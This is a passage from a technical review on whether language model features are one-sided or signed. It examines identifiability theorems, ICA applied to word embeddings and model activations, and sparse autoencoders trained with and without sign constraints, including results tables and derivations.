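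This argument holds only if both the sources and the units are nonnegative. If the sources could take any combination of signs, $As$ would sometimes have negative entries for any invertible $A$, and this network has no bias to raise them above zero.

### ReLU outputs, linear outputs and signed sources

To test the theorem, Zhou and Klindt generated data from five sources and 100 classes, passed the sources through a fixed nonlinear network, and trained encoders with five output units. The sources were either exponential or on a sphere, and the output units were either ReLU or linear. They ran each of the four combinations with ten random seeds. All four recovered the sources almost perfectly up to a linear map, but only exponential sources with ReLU units came close to one source per unit.

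The networks converged slowly. Recovery is measured by the mean correlation between units and sources under the best one-to-one matching, and a perfect score is 1. Without weight decay, only three of the ten ReLU networks reached 0.90 within a million updates. With a weight decay of 0.03, all ten did, half of them within about 134,000 updates. This fits the theorem, which requires a preference for low energy.

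They then used this weight decay as a reference and changed one assumption at a time. The table shows some of the results, averaged over ten seeds.

| Change from the reference | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| None (ReLU, exponential sources) | 0.994 |
| Leaky ReLU, which lets small negative values through | 0.987 |
| Linear output | 0.968 |
| Sources correlated within classes (0.5) | 0.968 |
| No weight decay | 0.829 |
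| Log-normal sources | 0.668 |
| Each source's sign flipped with probability 0.1 | 0.770 |
| Each source's sign flipped with probability 0.5 | 0.049 |

With weight decay, a linear output does nearly as well as a ReLU, so in this experiment the sign of the sources matters much more than the sign of the units. But the last two rows are probably an unfair test of signed features. The researchers flipped the signs independently, so a source's sign contains no information about the class. The class probabilities depend only on the magnitudes $|s_i|$, which an ideal classifier would represent.

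The measured correlations fit this explanation. If both signs are equally likely, $|s_i|$ and $s_i$ are uncorrelated, which is close to the measured 0.049. If a tenth of the signs are flipped, the correlation can't exceed 0.8, and the measured value is 0.770. A unit that lost only the negative half of a Laplace source would still have a correlation of 0.82 with that source. The ablation therefore doesn't show what nonnegative units do with a feature whose sign matters for the task, such as positive or negative sentiment.

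The log-normal result may have a similar cause. If the classes differ only in the scale of each source, the log-ratios for log-normal sources are linear in the sources' logarithms, so the network would learn those.

### When there are more sources than units

The axis-alignment theorem requires exactly as many units as sources, which rules out superposition. If the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders are even roughly the right size, language models have many times more sources than units. Tight scattering also rules out superposition, because it requires linearly independent columns and therefore at most as many sources as dimensions. The axis-alignment theorem also requires the units to be nonnegative and to feed directly into the final prediction. Residual stream coordinates take both signs, and the hidden units of an MLP do not feed directly into the prediction.

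Zhou and Klindt prove that with fewer than $n'$ units ($m < n'$), the best encoder is generally not a linear function of the sources. In their experiment with $n' = 8$, nonlinear encoders with 2, 4 or 6 units predicted the classes better than linear ones, and with 8 or more units, both were nearly perfect. It seems plausible that next-token probabilities depend on more independent directions than GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions. If so, we should expect the model to distort its features to some extent.

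The case more favourable to sparse autoencoders is $n' \le m < n$. Here the class depends on the $n$ sources only through $n'$ measurements $A^*s$. Zhou and Klindt add two assumptions: at most $k$ sources are active at once, and the spark of $A^*$, which is the smallest number of linearly dependent columns, is greater than $2k$. They prove that the part of the network's activity that affects its predictions, $As$, then determines all $n$ sources, given $A$. If two different $k$-sparse source vectors produced the same activity, their difference would have at most $2k$ nonzero entries and would give a linear dependence among at most $2k$ columns, which the spark condition rules out. The result doesn't require the sources or the units to be nonnegative.

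Antipodal pairs violate the spark condition even for $k = 1$, because the columns $a$ and $-a$ are linearly dependent and the spark is therefore 2. If the sources may be signed, a value of 1 on the first column produces the same activity as a value of −1 on the second. Knowing that the sources are nonnegative would resolve this ambiguity, but not the one that arises when both sources are active and partly cancel. So the theorem doesn't cover the arrangement that the small networks of Elhage and colleagues often learned for sparse one-sided features.

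Even when the sources are determined given $A$, we may not be able to find them in practice, because we don't know $A$. Zhou and Klindt ran a test with 16 nonnegative sources and 8 measurements. Sparse regression, which was given $A$, recovered the sources almost perfectly with one, two or three active at a time. Dense linear regression explained only about half of the variance. Dictionary learning, which has to estimate $A$ as a sparse autoencoder does, reached a mean correlation of about 0.86 with one active source and did notably worse with more. That falls short of the perfect recovery claimed for dictionary learning in the paper's abstract, even though the problem was small and noiseless.

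### Matching units across models

If two networks each gave the same sources their own units, a unit that cleanly represents a source in one should have a counterpart in the other. Zhou and Klindt looked for this pattern by computing each unit's automated interpretability score and its highest absolute correlation with any unit of a second model. In four vision models, the more interpretable units had better matches in all twelve directed comparisons. They found a similar but weaker pattern in the last MLPs of GPT-2, Pythia-70M and TinyLlama, using 100,000 common words as inputs. In recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques, the correlations between interpretability and match quality were 0.158 and 0.135, and neither was statistically significant.

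A different theory also predicts shared units. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that when ReLU or softplus networks agree up to an affine map in adjacent layers, their individual units must also agree, provided the task is hard enough and the networks make sufficient use of their nonlinearities.

The comparison of language models is weak evidence about nonnegative features. None of the three models has strictly nonnegative MLP units. GPT-2 and Pythia use an activation function that dips slightly below zero, and TinyLlama multiplies two signals that can differ in sign. The comparison also uses absolute correlation, which counts a unit and its negative as a perfect match, so two models could pass the test while representing the same feature with opposite signs.

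## What signed ICA finds in embeddings and language model activations

Ordinary ICA treats a component and its negative alike. Researchers usually fit it with FastICA, whose most common measure of non-Gaussianity uses the average of $\log\cosh(s)$. This function has the same value for $s$ and $-s$, so it doesn't favour one-sided components, meaning those with all their large values on one side. If the components fitted to a language model are one-sided anyway, the one-sidedness must come from the data.

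Skewness, the average cube of a standardised variable, measures this kind of lopsidedness. It is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive when the long tail is on the positive side. The table compares skewness with excess kurtosis for three features that are active on 1% of tokens and zero otherwise.

| Value when active | Skewness | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Always +1 | 9.8 | 95 |
| +1 nine times in ten, otherwise −1 | 7.8 | 96 |
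| +1 or −1 equally often | 0 | 97 |

Kurtosis is nearly the same for all three rows, so high kurtosis suggests that a component is sparse but not that it is one-sided. Skewness separates the first and last rows, but a component can be strongly skewed and still have a smaller, meaningful negative side, as in the middle row.

### Components of word embeddings

Researchers first tried ICA on word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that tend to occur near it. In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) trained 300-dimensional embeddings on a corpus of 17 million tokens, then centred, whitened and rotated them. The resulting components were far less Gaussian than principal components, measured by both skewness and kurtosis. Most words had large values on only a few components. For example, "ferrari" scored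 highly on one for cars and another for Italian things.

Since ICA does not determine the signs of components, Yamagiwa and colleagues flipped each component to make its skewness positive. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) follows the same convention for GloVe, a public set of embeddings for 400,000 words. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira also follow it in *Axis Tour* (2024), where they interpret a large skewness as a sign that a component has a distinctive meaning. Because this convention makes every component's skewness positive, only the size of the skewness is evidence of one-sidedness.

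To test whether the components were interpretable, Yamagiwa and colleagues took the five highest-scoring words on each and added an unrelated word, the intruder. They divided the intruder's distance from the five words by the average distance among the five. The ratio was 1.57 for ICA, 1.26 for varimax (an older rotation method), 1.13 for principal components and 1.04 for a whitening method without such a rotation. The top words all come from the end with the long tail, so the test doesn't show whether the other end has a meaning.

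They also fitted ICA separately to embeddings for seven languages, again flipped each component according to its skewness, and used translated words to match components between languages. The matched components had clearly positive correlations, and most other pairs had correlations near zero. If most components were symmetric, the sign of their skewness would be an accident of sampling, and many counterparts would have strongly negative correlations. The result therefore suggests that the long tail tends to have the same meaning in different languages. This evidence is indirect, because they matched components by looking for the highest positive correlations, and the published comparison covers only the 100 best-matched components out of 300.

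Musil and Mareček (2024), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, fitted 512 components to embeddings trained on news and parliamentary text and counted how many were one-sided. They assigned each word to the component on which it had the largest absolute value, and called a component one-sided if more than 70% of its words were on the same side of zero. On average over several runs, about 361 components were one-sided and about 161 were spread out (these add up to slightly more than 512). They suspected that the spread-out components were mostly noise.

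Annotators also took an intruder test on both ends of every component, 1,024 ends in all. They picked the intruder from five words in 42% of cases, compared with 31% for the original embedding coordinates and 20% for guessing. If annotators always succeeded on coherent sets of words and guessed on the rest, about 276 of the ends were coherent. That could mean 276 components with one coherent end each, or half as many with two. Better evidence for one-sidedness is that GPT-3.5's success at an end correlated at 0.65 with the share of the vocabulary assigned to that end, so the end with more words was usually easier to interpret.

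At least one component, from embeddings trained on Wikipedia, was a clear exception. It had words such as "headmistress", "abbess" and "actresses" at one end and men's first names at the other. Both ends are meaningful and they differ in gender, though they aren't exact opposites, since one consists mainly of roles and the other of names. In the news embeddings, by contrast, "man" and "woman" were on the same side of a component for people.

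A method called POLAR deliberately builds axes with two meaningful ends, each axis running between a pair of opposites such as cold and hot. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared it with ICA components that they had ordered by meaning and merged into fewer dimensions. On analogy, similarity and categorisation tasks, the merged components did as well as POLAR or better for most numbers of dimensions. The two methods also reduce the number of dimensions differently, so this result doesn't show that opposites are the wrong way to describe word meanings.

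### From words to hidden states

In *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features*, Musil and Mareček (2024) moved from word embeddings to the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. They collected 250,000 words from text the model had generated, inserted each into the prompt "The meaning of the word", and recorded the activation vector at the last token in layer 8. They reduced these vectors to 512 or 1,024 dimensions and ran FastICA. Among the 512 components for the larger model, more than 20 corresponded to particular languages, more than 15 to types of place and more than 40 to programming.

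This study can't show whether the components were one-sided, because the researchers assumed that they were. GPT-4o named both ends of each component, and the researchers kept the name for the end with more strongly scoring words. They then converted the scores to binary features by checking whether the absolute value exceeded a threshold. If a component had women's roles at one end and men's names at the other, this step would give both groups the same feature. The researchers justify the assumption by saying that components of word embeddings are almost always one-sided, a stronger claim than the 361 to 161 split they had found earlier supports.

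*Sparse autoencoders* soon became more popular than ICA. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) compares the two by measuring how well a written description of a feature predicts its activations. With 150 features per method, autoencoder features scored better overall, but ICA was about as good in layer 4, and the autoencoder's advantage was minimal in the final layer. For two other baselines, random directions and the model's own coordinates, the researchers replaced all negative activations with zeros, so the test ignored the negative side of each direction.

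### How dependent the components are

Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, measured the dependence remaining between pairs of components after the fit by averaging $s_i^2 s_j^2$. With standardised components, this average is 1 if the two are independent, and larger if they tend to have large values, positive or negative, on the same words.

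For 300-dimensional word embeddings, the value was 1.93 for the dishes and beer components, 2.32 for the DNA and acids components, and 0.99 for the dishes component and one about historical figures such as astronomers and philosophers. Words such as "ribose" and "deoxyribose" contributed a lot to the value for DNA and acids because they scored highly on both components. Oyama and colleagues also asked GPT-4o mini which of two components was closer in meaning to a third. It chose the one with the strongest dependence in 69% of cases and a weakly dependent one in 27%, and was undecided in the rest.

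The independence assumption is therefore false for these components, but how much this would harm nonnegative ICA depends on sparsity. As a rough guide, suppose that two on-off features have the value 2.32. If each is active on 1% of words, they occur together about 2.3 times as often as they would by chance, but their correlation is only 0.014, so whitening would barely distort them. If each is active on 20% of words, the same value implies a correlation of 0.59, and whitening would distort them seriously. Small correlations could also add up, since a feature like DNA is related to many others. Oyama and colleagues studied only one type of word embedding, so activations inside a language model could be more or less dependent.

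### Fitting ICA to whole layers

Liu and Han's ICA Lens is the most thorough application of ICA to language models so far. They argue that ICA did badly in earlier comparisons partly because researchers used a standard implementation that often fails to converge when run on activations. Barez and colleagues also present the new results as a revision of the earlier ones. The models are GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, all small by current standards.

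Liu and Han fitted ICA to each model's token embeddings and to a million activation vectors per layer. They divided each activation vector by its length before centring and whitening, which keeps a few tokens with extremely long vectors from dominating the fit. The tokens came from 10,000 documents, with up to 1,024 tokens of each document as context.

FastICA normally stops when every component has almost stopped changing, so a few unstable components can make a whole layer fail. With raw activations, only 2 of GPT-2's 12 layers met this standard. Dividing each activation by its length raised the number to 8, and Liu and Han reached 10 by also accepting layers in which 95% of components had settled. If a layer still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again. The unstable components suggest that not every dimension of the residual stream contains a clear non-Gaussian source.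 In a later release, *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b*, all 26 layers have the full 2,304 components, but every fit ran for exactly 50 iterations. This looks like a fixed limit, so we can't infer from the full counts that all the components converged.

Liu and Han measured the excess kurtosis of activations along three kinds of direction. In all three models, random directions were close to Gaussian, the decoder directions of public sparse autoencoders had higher kurtosis, and ICA components had the highest. ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions, so its lead is unsurprising. The autoencoder result is more informative because autoencoders have a different objective and still find such directions.

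The comparison probably understates the kurtosis of the autoencoders' features, because Liu and Han used reading directions for ICA but writing directions for the autoencoders. If features aren't orthogonal, projecting onto a writing direction also picks up other features, and the mixture looks more Gaussian. Liu and Han report kurtosis but not skewness, so their results show that sparse or heavy-tailed directions exist, but not whether the tails are on one side or both.

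### The audit of 150 components

Liu and Han then drew 50 converged components at random from each model. For each component, an annotator looked at the texts with the strongest scores, proposed a label, and tested it on new prompts. The annotator labeled 142 of the 150 components, 127 of them with high confidence. The largest group, 54 components, responded to particular words, while others responded to phrases, topics, repetition or position in the document.

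A second expert checked the 127 high-confidence labels by writing, for each one, prompts that should activate the component and similar prompts that should not. The tests fully supported 121 labels and partially supported the other 6. The second expert could see the original labels, so the check wasn't blind, but including prompts that should not activate the component makes a wrong label harder to defend.

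Six of the eight components without a label had an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less, which fits the suspicion that some components are mostly noise. By comparison, the "after" component described below had an excess kurtosis of 298. But one unlabeled component had an excess kurtosis of 75.

The annotators labelled only the side of each component with the strongest absolute score, so a component with a meaningful dominant side counted as a success whether or not its other side was meaningful. Liu and Han allow the two sides to have different labels, and their annotators sometimes looked at examples from the opposite side. The main limitation for our purposes is that the figure of 142 out of 150 can't be used to estimate how many components are one-sided, because it measures only how often the dominant side makes sense.

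**The "after" component.** Component 192 in the first layer of GPT-2 Small comes close to a one-sided feature. Its scores were:

| Text up to the tested word | Score |
|---|---|
| I went outside to play **after** | −22.4 |
| The puppy ran **after** | −22.7 |
| I went outside to play **when** | −1.0 |
| The puppy ran **through** | +1.5 |

The negative sign is arbitrary. The score is large in magnitude when the word is present and comparatively close to zero when it is absent. Scores have variance 1, so at most about 0.2% of tokens can have scores as large as 22 in magnitude. The component responds to the word in two different senses, following in time and chasing, so it seems to detect the word itself.

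The controls "when" and "through" only show what happens if the feature is absent. Testing whether the component has a meaningful opposite side would require a word like "before". Other examples follow the same pattern and also lack a test of the opposite. A component for video-game language scored 21.5 and 16.4 on sentences about games, and 0.2 and −0.3 on sentences with similar grammar about dinner and office work. Those controls rule out a response to grammar, but video-game language has no obvious opposite to test.

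**King and queen.** In word embeddings, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" famously gives a vector close to "queen". This suggests a single direction for gender, with male words on one side and female words on the other. Liu and Han listed the five components with the largest absolute scores for these and other words in Qwen's token embeddings. "King" and "queen" shared a component for royalty. "Queen" also had a component labelled "Woman, Female" and one for the letter Q, while the other components for "king" concerned the letter K, word form and common tokens. Similarly, "actress" had the female component, but "actor" had no male counterpart among its top five.

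If one symmetric gender axis separated these pairs, we would expect "king" and "actor" to score strongly on the opposite side of the component that is prominent for "queen" and "actress". The ranking uses absolute values, so such scores would have appeared in the list. The examples therefore count against a symmetric axis and fit a one-sided feature that marks a word as female. But they cover only a few words, and a weaker score on the male side could have fallen outside the top five. "Father" did have a component labelled "Men, Male", but Liu and Han label the two sides of a component separately, so the male and female labels could belong to the same component.

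### Splitting scores for the benchmark

Liu and Han also evaluated ICA on SAEBench, a set of tests designed for sparse autoencoders. The latents of these autoencoders are usually nonnegative, so Liu and Han used sign splitting to turn each signed ICA score into two nonnegative features.

The sparse probing test averages each feature over all tokens of a text. For a concept such as world news, it selects the features whose averages differ most between texts with and without the concept, then trains a linear classifier on only those features. Across eight datasets and two layers per model, ICA was competitive with public autoencoders and better than principal components. In Gemma 2 2B, it also beat autoencoders with smaller dictionaries, so having few features can't fully explain its performance.

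The other test, targeted probe perturbation, removes the features most associated with one class and measures whether the classifier for that class loses more accuracy than the classifiers for other classes. ICA did better than public autoencoders when the benchmark removed a small or medium number of features. With larger numbers, the autoencoders caught up and sometimes did better, partly because the same number of features is a larger share of ICA's components than of an autoencoder's. Liu and Han note that other researchers have found this test sensitive to its settings.

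Sign splitting matters here because a component can be positive on some tokens of a text and negative on others. The average of its signed score can then be near zero, while the averages of the two halves keep both responses. The principal components were split too, so splitting doesn't explain why ICA beat them, but it may have helped ICA against the autoencoders. Good results with the two halves don't show that both are meaningful. It would help to know how often the classifiers relied on both halves of the same component.

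### Overlap with autoencoder directions

For each ICA component, Liu and Han found the most similar decoder direction in a public autoencoder for the same layer. Most components had a moderate match. In GPT-2 Small, the absolute cosine similarities of these matches ranged from 0.10 to 0.75 among the audited components, with a median of 0.44. For comparison, a random direction in 768 dimensions would have a best match of around 0.15 among 30,000 other random directions.

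The median case is the "after" component. On its strongest example, the matching autoencoder latent was more active than any other, so the two methods seem to have found the same feature despite the moderate similarity. In the weakest cases, the nearest latent was inactive on the component's strongest example. ICA components also tended to stay active over several words, such as "bank", "deposit" and "cash", while autoencoder latents more often peaked on a single word.

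Liu and Han used the absolute value of the similarity, which makes sense because the sign of an ICA component is arbitrary. But we could learn more about sidedness by looking for matches at both ends of each component. A nonnegative autoencoder needs two opposite latents to represent a signed feature, so a component with a good match at only one end would be better evidence of a one-sided feature. Much of the software around ICA Lens also ignores sign. For example, the released version measures a component's share of an activation by its squared score.

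### What centring and normalisation do to the zero point

In ICA Lens, a score of zero corresponds to a feature's average over the million sampled tokens, which generally differs from its value when the feature is absent. If an on-off feature is active on a share $p$ of tokens, its standardised score when inactive is $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. This is −0.04 for a feature active on 0.2% of tokens, so the difference hardly matters, but it is −0.33 for one active on 10% of tokens and −1 for one active on half of them. After sign splitting, the negative half of such a feature would be active whenever the feature is absent, even though the feature is one-sided.

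We can undo centring by multiplying the stored average by the reading map and adding the result to the scores. Pehlevan and colleagues did the equivalent for one of their baselines when they applied an unmixing matrix learned from centred data to the uncentred inputs. The scores are then relative to the origin of the fitted space, which is the right zero point only if the activations contain no unknown offset.

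Dividing by length is a more serious change, because it isn't a linear operation. If $x = As$, then

$$\frac{x}{\|x\|} = A\,\frac{s}{\|x\|},$$

so every source is divided by a number that depends on all the sources. Take two sources with orthogonal columns of length 1. If their values are (3, 0), the normalised values are (1, 0). If they are (3, 4), the normalised values are (0.6, 0.8). The first source equals 3 in both cases, but its coefficient drops from 1 to 0.6 because the second source is active. Independent sources therefore become dependent, and some information about their strength disappears.

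Since the length is positive, normalisation alone doesn't change a source's sign or make a zero source nonzero. With an offset $b$, however, the normalised vector also contains $b/\|x\|$, which varies between tokens. Subtracting the mean can't remove this variation, which could appear in ICA as an additional source. ICA Lens' *Future projects* page lists the effect of normalisation on the geometry of activations as an open question, and steering (changing a model's behaviour by editing component scores) as something that needs further testing.

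### Nonnegative ICA itself

Nobody appears to have published work applying nonnegative ICA to language model activations. Recent work on the method, such as that of Lipshutz and colleagues, concerns neural circuits and general signal separation. Liu and Han come closest, but they impose nonnegativity only after fitting, by splitting the scores.

One could get a first answer from the existing fits by adding back the mean, counting how often each component falls on either side of zero, and calculating $J$, the squared negative part that nonnegative ICA minimises. One could then continue the rotation from there to see how far $J$ falls. Noise, an offset or superposition can keep $J$ above zero even if every feature is one-sided, so it would help to run the same procedure on synthetic activations with the same number of dimensions, once with one-sided features and once with signed ones.

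## Sparse autoencoders trained with and without a sign constraint

Changing one function in a sparse autoencoder's encoder can allow or forbid negative latents. A fairly direct experiment is therefore to train two autoencoders on the same activations, one with a nonnegative code and one with a signed code, and compare how well they reconstruct the activations. A nonnegative code needs two latents for every signed feature, so if language models had many signed features, the signed code should have an advantage. Two groups have reported such an advantage, but a third found the opposite on real activations, and a signed code can also do better when every feature is one-sided.

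### How the constraint enters the encoder

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, derived the usual encoders from sparse coding, the classical problem of describing a vector $x$ with few entries of a dictionary $D$:

$$\min_z\; \tfrac12\|x - Dz - b\|^2 + \lambda R(z),$$

where $R$ penalises codes that aren't sparse. The proximal gradient method solves this in repeated steps. Each step first moves the code in the direction that reduces the reconstruction error, which gives some vector $u$. It then replaces $u$ with

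$$\operatorname{prox}(u) = \arg\min_z\; \tfrac12\|z - u\|^2 + \lambda R(z),$$

a code that stays close to $u$ but has a smaller penalty. If we start from $z = 0$ with a step size of 1, the first step has $u = D^\top(x - b)$. An autoencoder stops after this one step and learns its own weights and biases for computing $u$. The choice of $R$ then determines the activation function.

Zhu and colleagues consider three penalties, each combined with the constraint $z \ge 0$:

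- If $R$ is the sum of the entries, each entry minimises $\tfrac12(z-u)^2 + \lambda z$, and the solution is $\max(u - \lambda, 0)$. This is a ReLU with a shifted input.
- If $R$ is the number of nonzero entries, keeping a positive entry costs $\lambda$ and setting it to zero costs $u^2/2$. The entry therefore survives unchanged if $u > \sqrt{2\lambda}$, which is a JumpReLU.
- If $R$ forbids more than $k$ nonzero entries, keeping a positive entry saves $u^2/2$, so the best code keeps the $k$ largest positive entries. This is the TopK encoder.

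In all three cases, a negative $u$ becomes zero only because of the constraint. Without it, keeping a negative entry reduces the error as much as keeping a positive one of the same size. The third penalty then gives AbsTopK, which keeps the $k$ entries with the largest absolute values, along with their signs.

For example, take $u = (2.0, -3.0, 0.5, -0.4)$:

| Activation function | Code |
|---|---|
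| ReLU, shifted by 1 | (1.0, 0, 0, 0) |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1 | (2.0, 0, 0, 0) |
| TopK, $k = 2$ | (2.0, 0, 0.5, 0) |
| AbsTopK, $k = 2$ | (2.0, −3.0, 0, 0) |

If the four dictionary directions are orthogonal and have length 1, the squared reconstruction error is the sum of the squares of the lost entries, which is 9.16 for TopK and 0.41 for AbsTopK. But if the TopK dictionary also contains the opposite of each direction, TopK selects from eight entries. The two largest are 3.0 and 2.0, so the reconstruction is the same as AbsTopK's.

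The derivation explains the form of the encoders but not how well they solve the sparse coding problem. Zhu and colleagues used dictionaries with 16 latents per dimension. For directions of length 1, the standard guarantee for the proximal gradient method then requires a step size of at most 1/16, not 1. The learned weights have to make up for the difference.

### AbsTopK on real activations

Zhu and colleagues trained TopK, JumpReLU and AbsTopK autoencoders on two middle layers each of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. The largest $k$ they tested was about a tenth of the model's dimension, ranging from 51 for Pythia-70M to 256 for Qwen3-4B. They trained each autoencoder on about 123 million tokens.

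Zhu and colleagues measured the reconstruction error relative to the size of the activation, and a score called loss recovered. This score is 1 if the language model predicts the next token as well with the reconstruction as with the original activation, and 0 if it does as badly as with the activation set to zero. AbsTopK had lower errors and recovered more of the loss than TopK and JumpReLU for most models and sparsity levels, although the other two were competitive in some settings. They report these results only in plots. They attribute the advantage to concepts with two directions, such as male and female, which a nonnegative code has to split into two features.

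AbsTopK also had the best score in six of eight comparisons on SAEBench's sparse probing test. A signed latent gives the probe two directions instead of one, so AbsTopK could have an advantage even if the two directions were unrelated.

Nelson and colleagues repeated the reconstruction test with their own training recipe, which was identical for both codes. They used layer 12 of Pythia-160M, the vision model DINOv2, and two synthetic datasets with known features. The data had 768 dimensions, and each dictionary had 4,096 latents, 40 of them active at a time. The table shows the mean squared errors.

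| Data | TopK | AbsTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, random directions | 0.447 | 0.318 |
| Synthetic, clustered directions | 0.357 | 0.303 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.166 | 0.177 |
| DINOv2 | 0.217 | 0.235 |

The synthetic features had signed, symmetric coefficients, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with all but the 40 largest in magnitude set to zero. AbsTopK reduced the error by 29% and 15% on this data but increased it by 7% and 8% on the real activations. If the features of Pythia-160M resembled the synthetic ones, we would expect AbsTopK to have reduced the error there too, so the result is some evidence against the model having mostly symmetric signed features.

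This is only weak evidence, because the two encoders differ in another way. TopK discards every negative input, including those caused by interference between features. AbsTopK treats a strongly negative input as an active latent, and its nearly linear encoder can't always separate interference from real features. When Nelson and colleagues gave a signed autoencoder an encoder with five steps instead of one, along with a penalty discussed below, its error on Pythia-160M fell to 0.148, below TopK's, but they didn't give TopK the same encoder. They suspect that differences in training explain why their results disagree with those of Zhu and colleagues, who also used larger dictionaries relative to the dimension and trained on about a quarter as many tokens.

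### Better reconstruction without signed features

At equal width, the comparison is biased in favour of the signed code. A nonnegative latent can only add positive multiples of its direction, which form a ray. A signed latent can also add negative multiples, which form a second ray, so a signed autoencoder with $H$ latents has $2H$ rays available instead of $H$.

The extra rays can help even if no feature is signed. Suppose a plane has four one-sided features, pointing right, up, left and down, which are active one at a time with varying strengths. A signed dictionary can represent them all perfectly with two latents, one horizontal and one vertical, while a nonnegative dictionary needs four. It would be wrong to conclude from the better reconstruction that the plane contains two signed features. Elhage and colleagues found that their small networks stored sparse one-sided features in such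 opposite pairs.

An autoencoder can reconstruct an activation perfectly even when the features it recovers are wrong. In the earlier example from Cui and colleagues, two opposite features partly cancel, leaving an activation of 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 along their line, which the autoencoder reconstructs exactly. A single signed latent with the value 0.2 would also reconstruct it exactly.

A fairer test gives the nonnegative code twice as many latents, because any signed dictionary of width $H$ has a nonnegative equivalent of width $2H$ that contains both $d$ and $-d$ for every direction $d$. The two dictionaries use the same number of active latents and produce the same reconstruction.

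### Half the width

In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) compared sparse autoencoders with and without a sign constraint. Their baseline, the Gated SAE, is a nonnegative autoencoder in which a gate determines whether a latent is active and a separate path sets its value. The sparsity penalty applies only to the gate. In an ordinary ReLU autoencoder, the penalty also shrinks the values of active latents, which makes the reconstruction worse.

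The Sign-Aware Gated SAE has a gate with two thresholds. Let $t_i = d_i^\top(x - b)$ be the projection of the centred activation onto dictionary direction $d_i$, and let $\pi_i = \alpha_i t_i + \beta_i$, with learned $\alpha_i > 0$ and $\beta_i$. The latent is

$$a_i = \begin{cases} \mathrm{ReLU}(g_i^+ t_i + m_i) & \text{if } \pi_i > \delta_i^+,\\ -\mathrm{ReLU}(-g_i^- t_i + m_i) & \text{if } \pi_i < -\delta_i^-,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

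The positive numbers $g_i^+$ and $g_i^-$ set the scale on each side, and $m_i$ is an offset. The latent is zero in the dead zone between the thresholds. To train the gate, Wieciech and colleagues add a second reconstruction term that depends only on the gate's output. Without this term, training failed, and 98% of the latents were never active. The researchers recommend using the same scale and threshold on both sides, because separate scales made almost no difference.

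They also calculated how many latents the signed code should save. Suppose that a nonnegative dictionary needs $H$ latents, one per feature, and that a fraction $p$ of the features come in pairs with exactly opposite directions. A signed dictionary can cover each pair with one latent, so it needs only

$$H_\pm = H\left(1 - \frac p2\right).$$

For instance, if 10% of the features belong to such pairs, a signed dictionary needs about 31,130 latents instead of 32,768. Half the width is enough only if every feature has an opposite ($p = 1$). The formula counts directions, so it doesn't distinguish one signed feature from two unrelated features on the same line. Each signed latent also needs three extra parameters, but with 2,048 dimensions, the signed dictionary still has fewer parameters if $p$ exceeds about 0.29%.

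A synthetic test confirms the formula for $p = 1$. Wieciech and colleagues generated data from 128 signed features in 512 dimensions. The signed autoencoder with 128 latents had a mean squared error of 0.00996. A Gated SAE had an error of 0.01298 with 128 latents and 0.00996 with 256.

The main language-model benchmark used autoencoders trained on a middle layer of Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B, both of which have 2,048 dimensions. In each model, autoencoders were trained on the MLP output, the attention output and the residual stream. Their dictionaries had 16,384 or 32,768 latents, and each size was trained with three random seeds at several levels of sparsity. The autoencoders were compared at 64 active latents per token.

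The signed dictionary with 16,384 latents reconstructed about as well as the Gated SAE with 32,768. The difference in $R^2$, the share of variance explained, ranged from −0.008 to +0.022 across the six sites. The signed dictionary also had a smaller share of dead latents (latents that are never active) at all six sites, with reductions between 0.35 and 0.82. On the MLP output of Pythia-1B, it needed about 50 active latents per token to recover 75% of the loss, compared with about 59 for the Gated SAE.

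The signed dictionary did slightly worse at both attention sites and on the residual stream of SmolLM3-3B. On that residual stream, its fraction of dead latents was also 0.10 higher than that of a Gated SAE of the same width. With more active latents, its deficit on SmolLM3-3B's attention output grew to 0.025.

### How many latents were in use

More than half of the Gated SAE's 32,768 latents were dead at each of the six sites, so its dictionary was effectively less than half that size. The table below gives rough counts of live latents, calculated from the dead fractions that Wieciech and colleagues report. The $R^2$ columns show the signed dictionary's score minus the Gated SAE's.

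| Site | Live, signed (16,384) | Live, Gated (16,384) | Live, Gated (32,768) | $R^2$ difference, equal width | $R^2$ difference, half width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, MLP | 16,400 | 8,600 | 8,600 | +0.017 | +0.016 |
| Pythia-1B, attention | 7,000 | 2,700 | 2,600 | −0.008 | −0.008 |
| Pythia-1B, residual | 16,400 | 16,100 | 15,000 | +0.0001 | +0.0005 |
| SmolLM3-3B, MLP | 16,400 | 7,900 | 5,900 | +0.013 | +0.022 |
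| SmolLM3-3B, attention | 11,100 | 1,800 | 1,900 | −0.006 | −0.007 |
| SmolLM3-3B, residual | 13,800 | 15,500 | 14,200 | −0.002 | −0.001 |

Doubling the width of the Gated SAE added almost no live latents at any site, although it reduced the error by 23% in the synthetic test. The half-width comparison gives both codes the same nominal number of rays, but the signed dictionary therefore had more rays in use at most sites.

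The signed autoencoder scored clearly higher at the two MLP sites, but this can't be evidence of signed features, because a Gated SAE with 32,768 latents could have copied the signed dictionary exactly. The Gated SAE's lower score means that training failed to find that solution, so the signed autoencoder was easier to train well. On the residual streams, where both codes had similar numbers of live latents, they reconstructed about equally well. This is only weak evidence that the extra rays don't matter, since nearly every autoencoder on SmolLM3-3B's residual stream had an $R^2$ above 0.99, which leaves little room for a difference.

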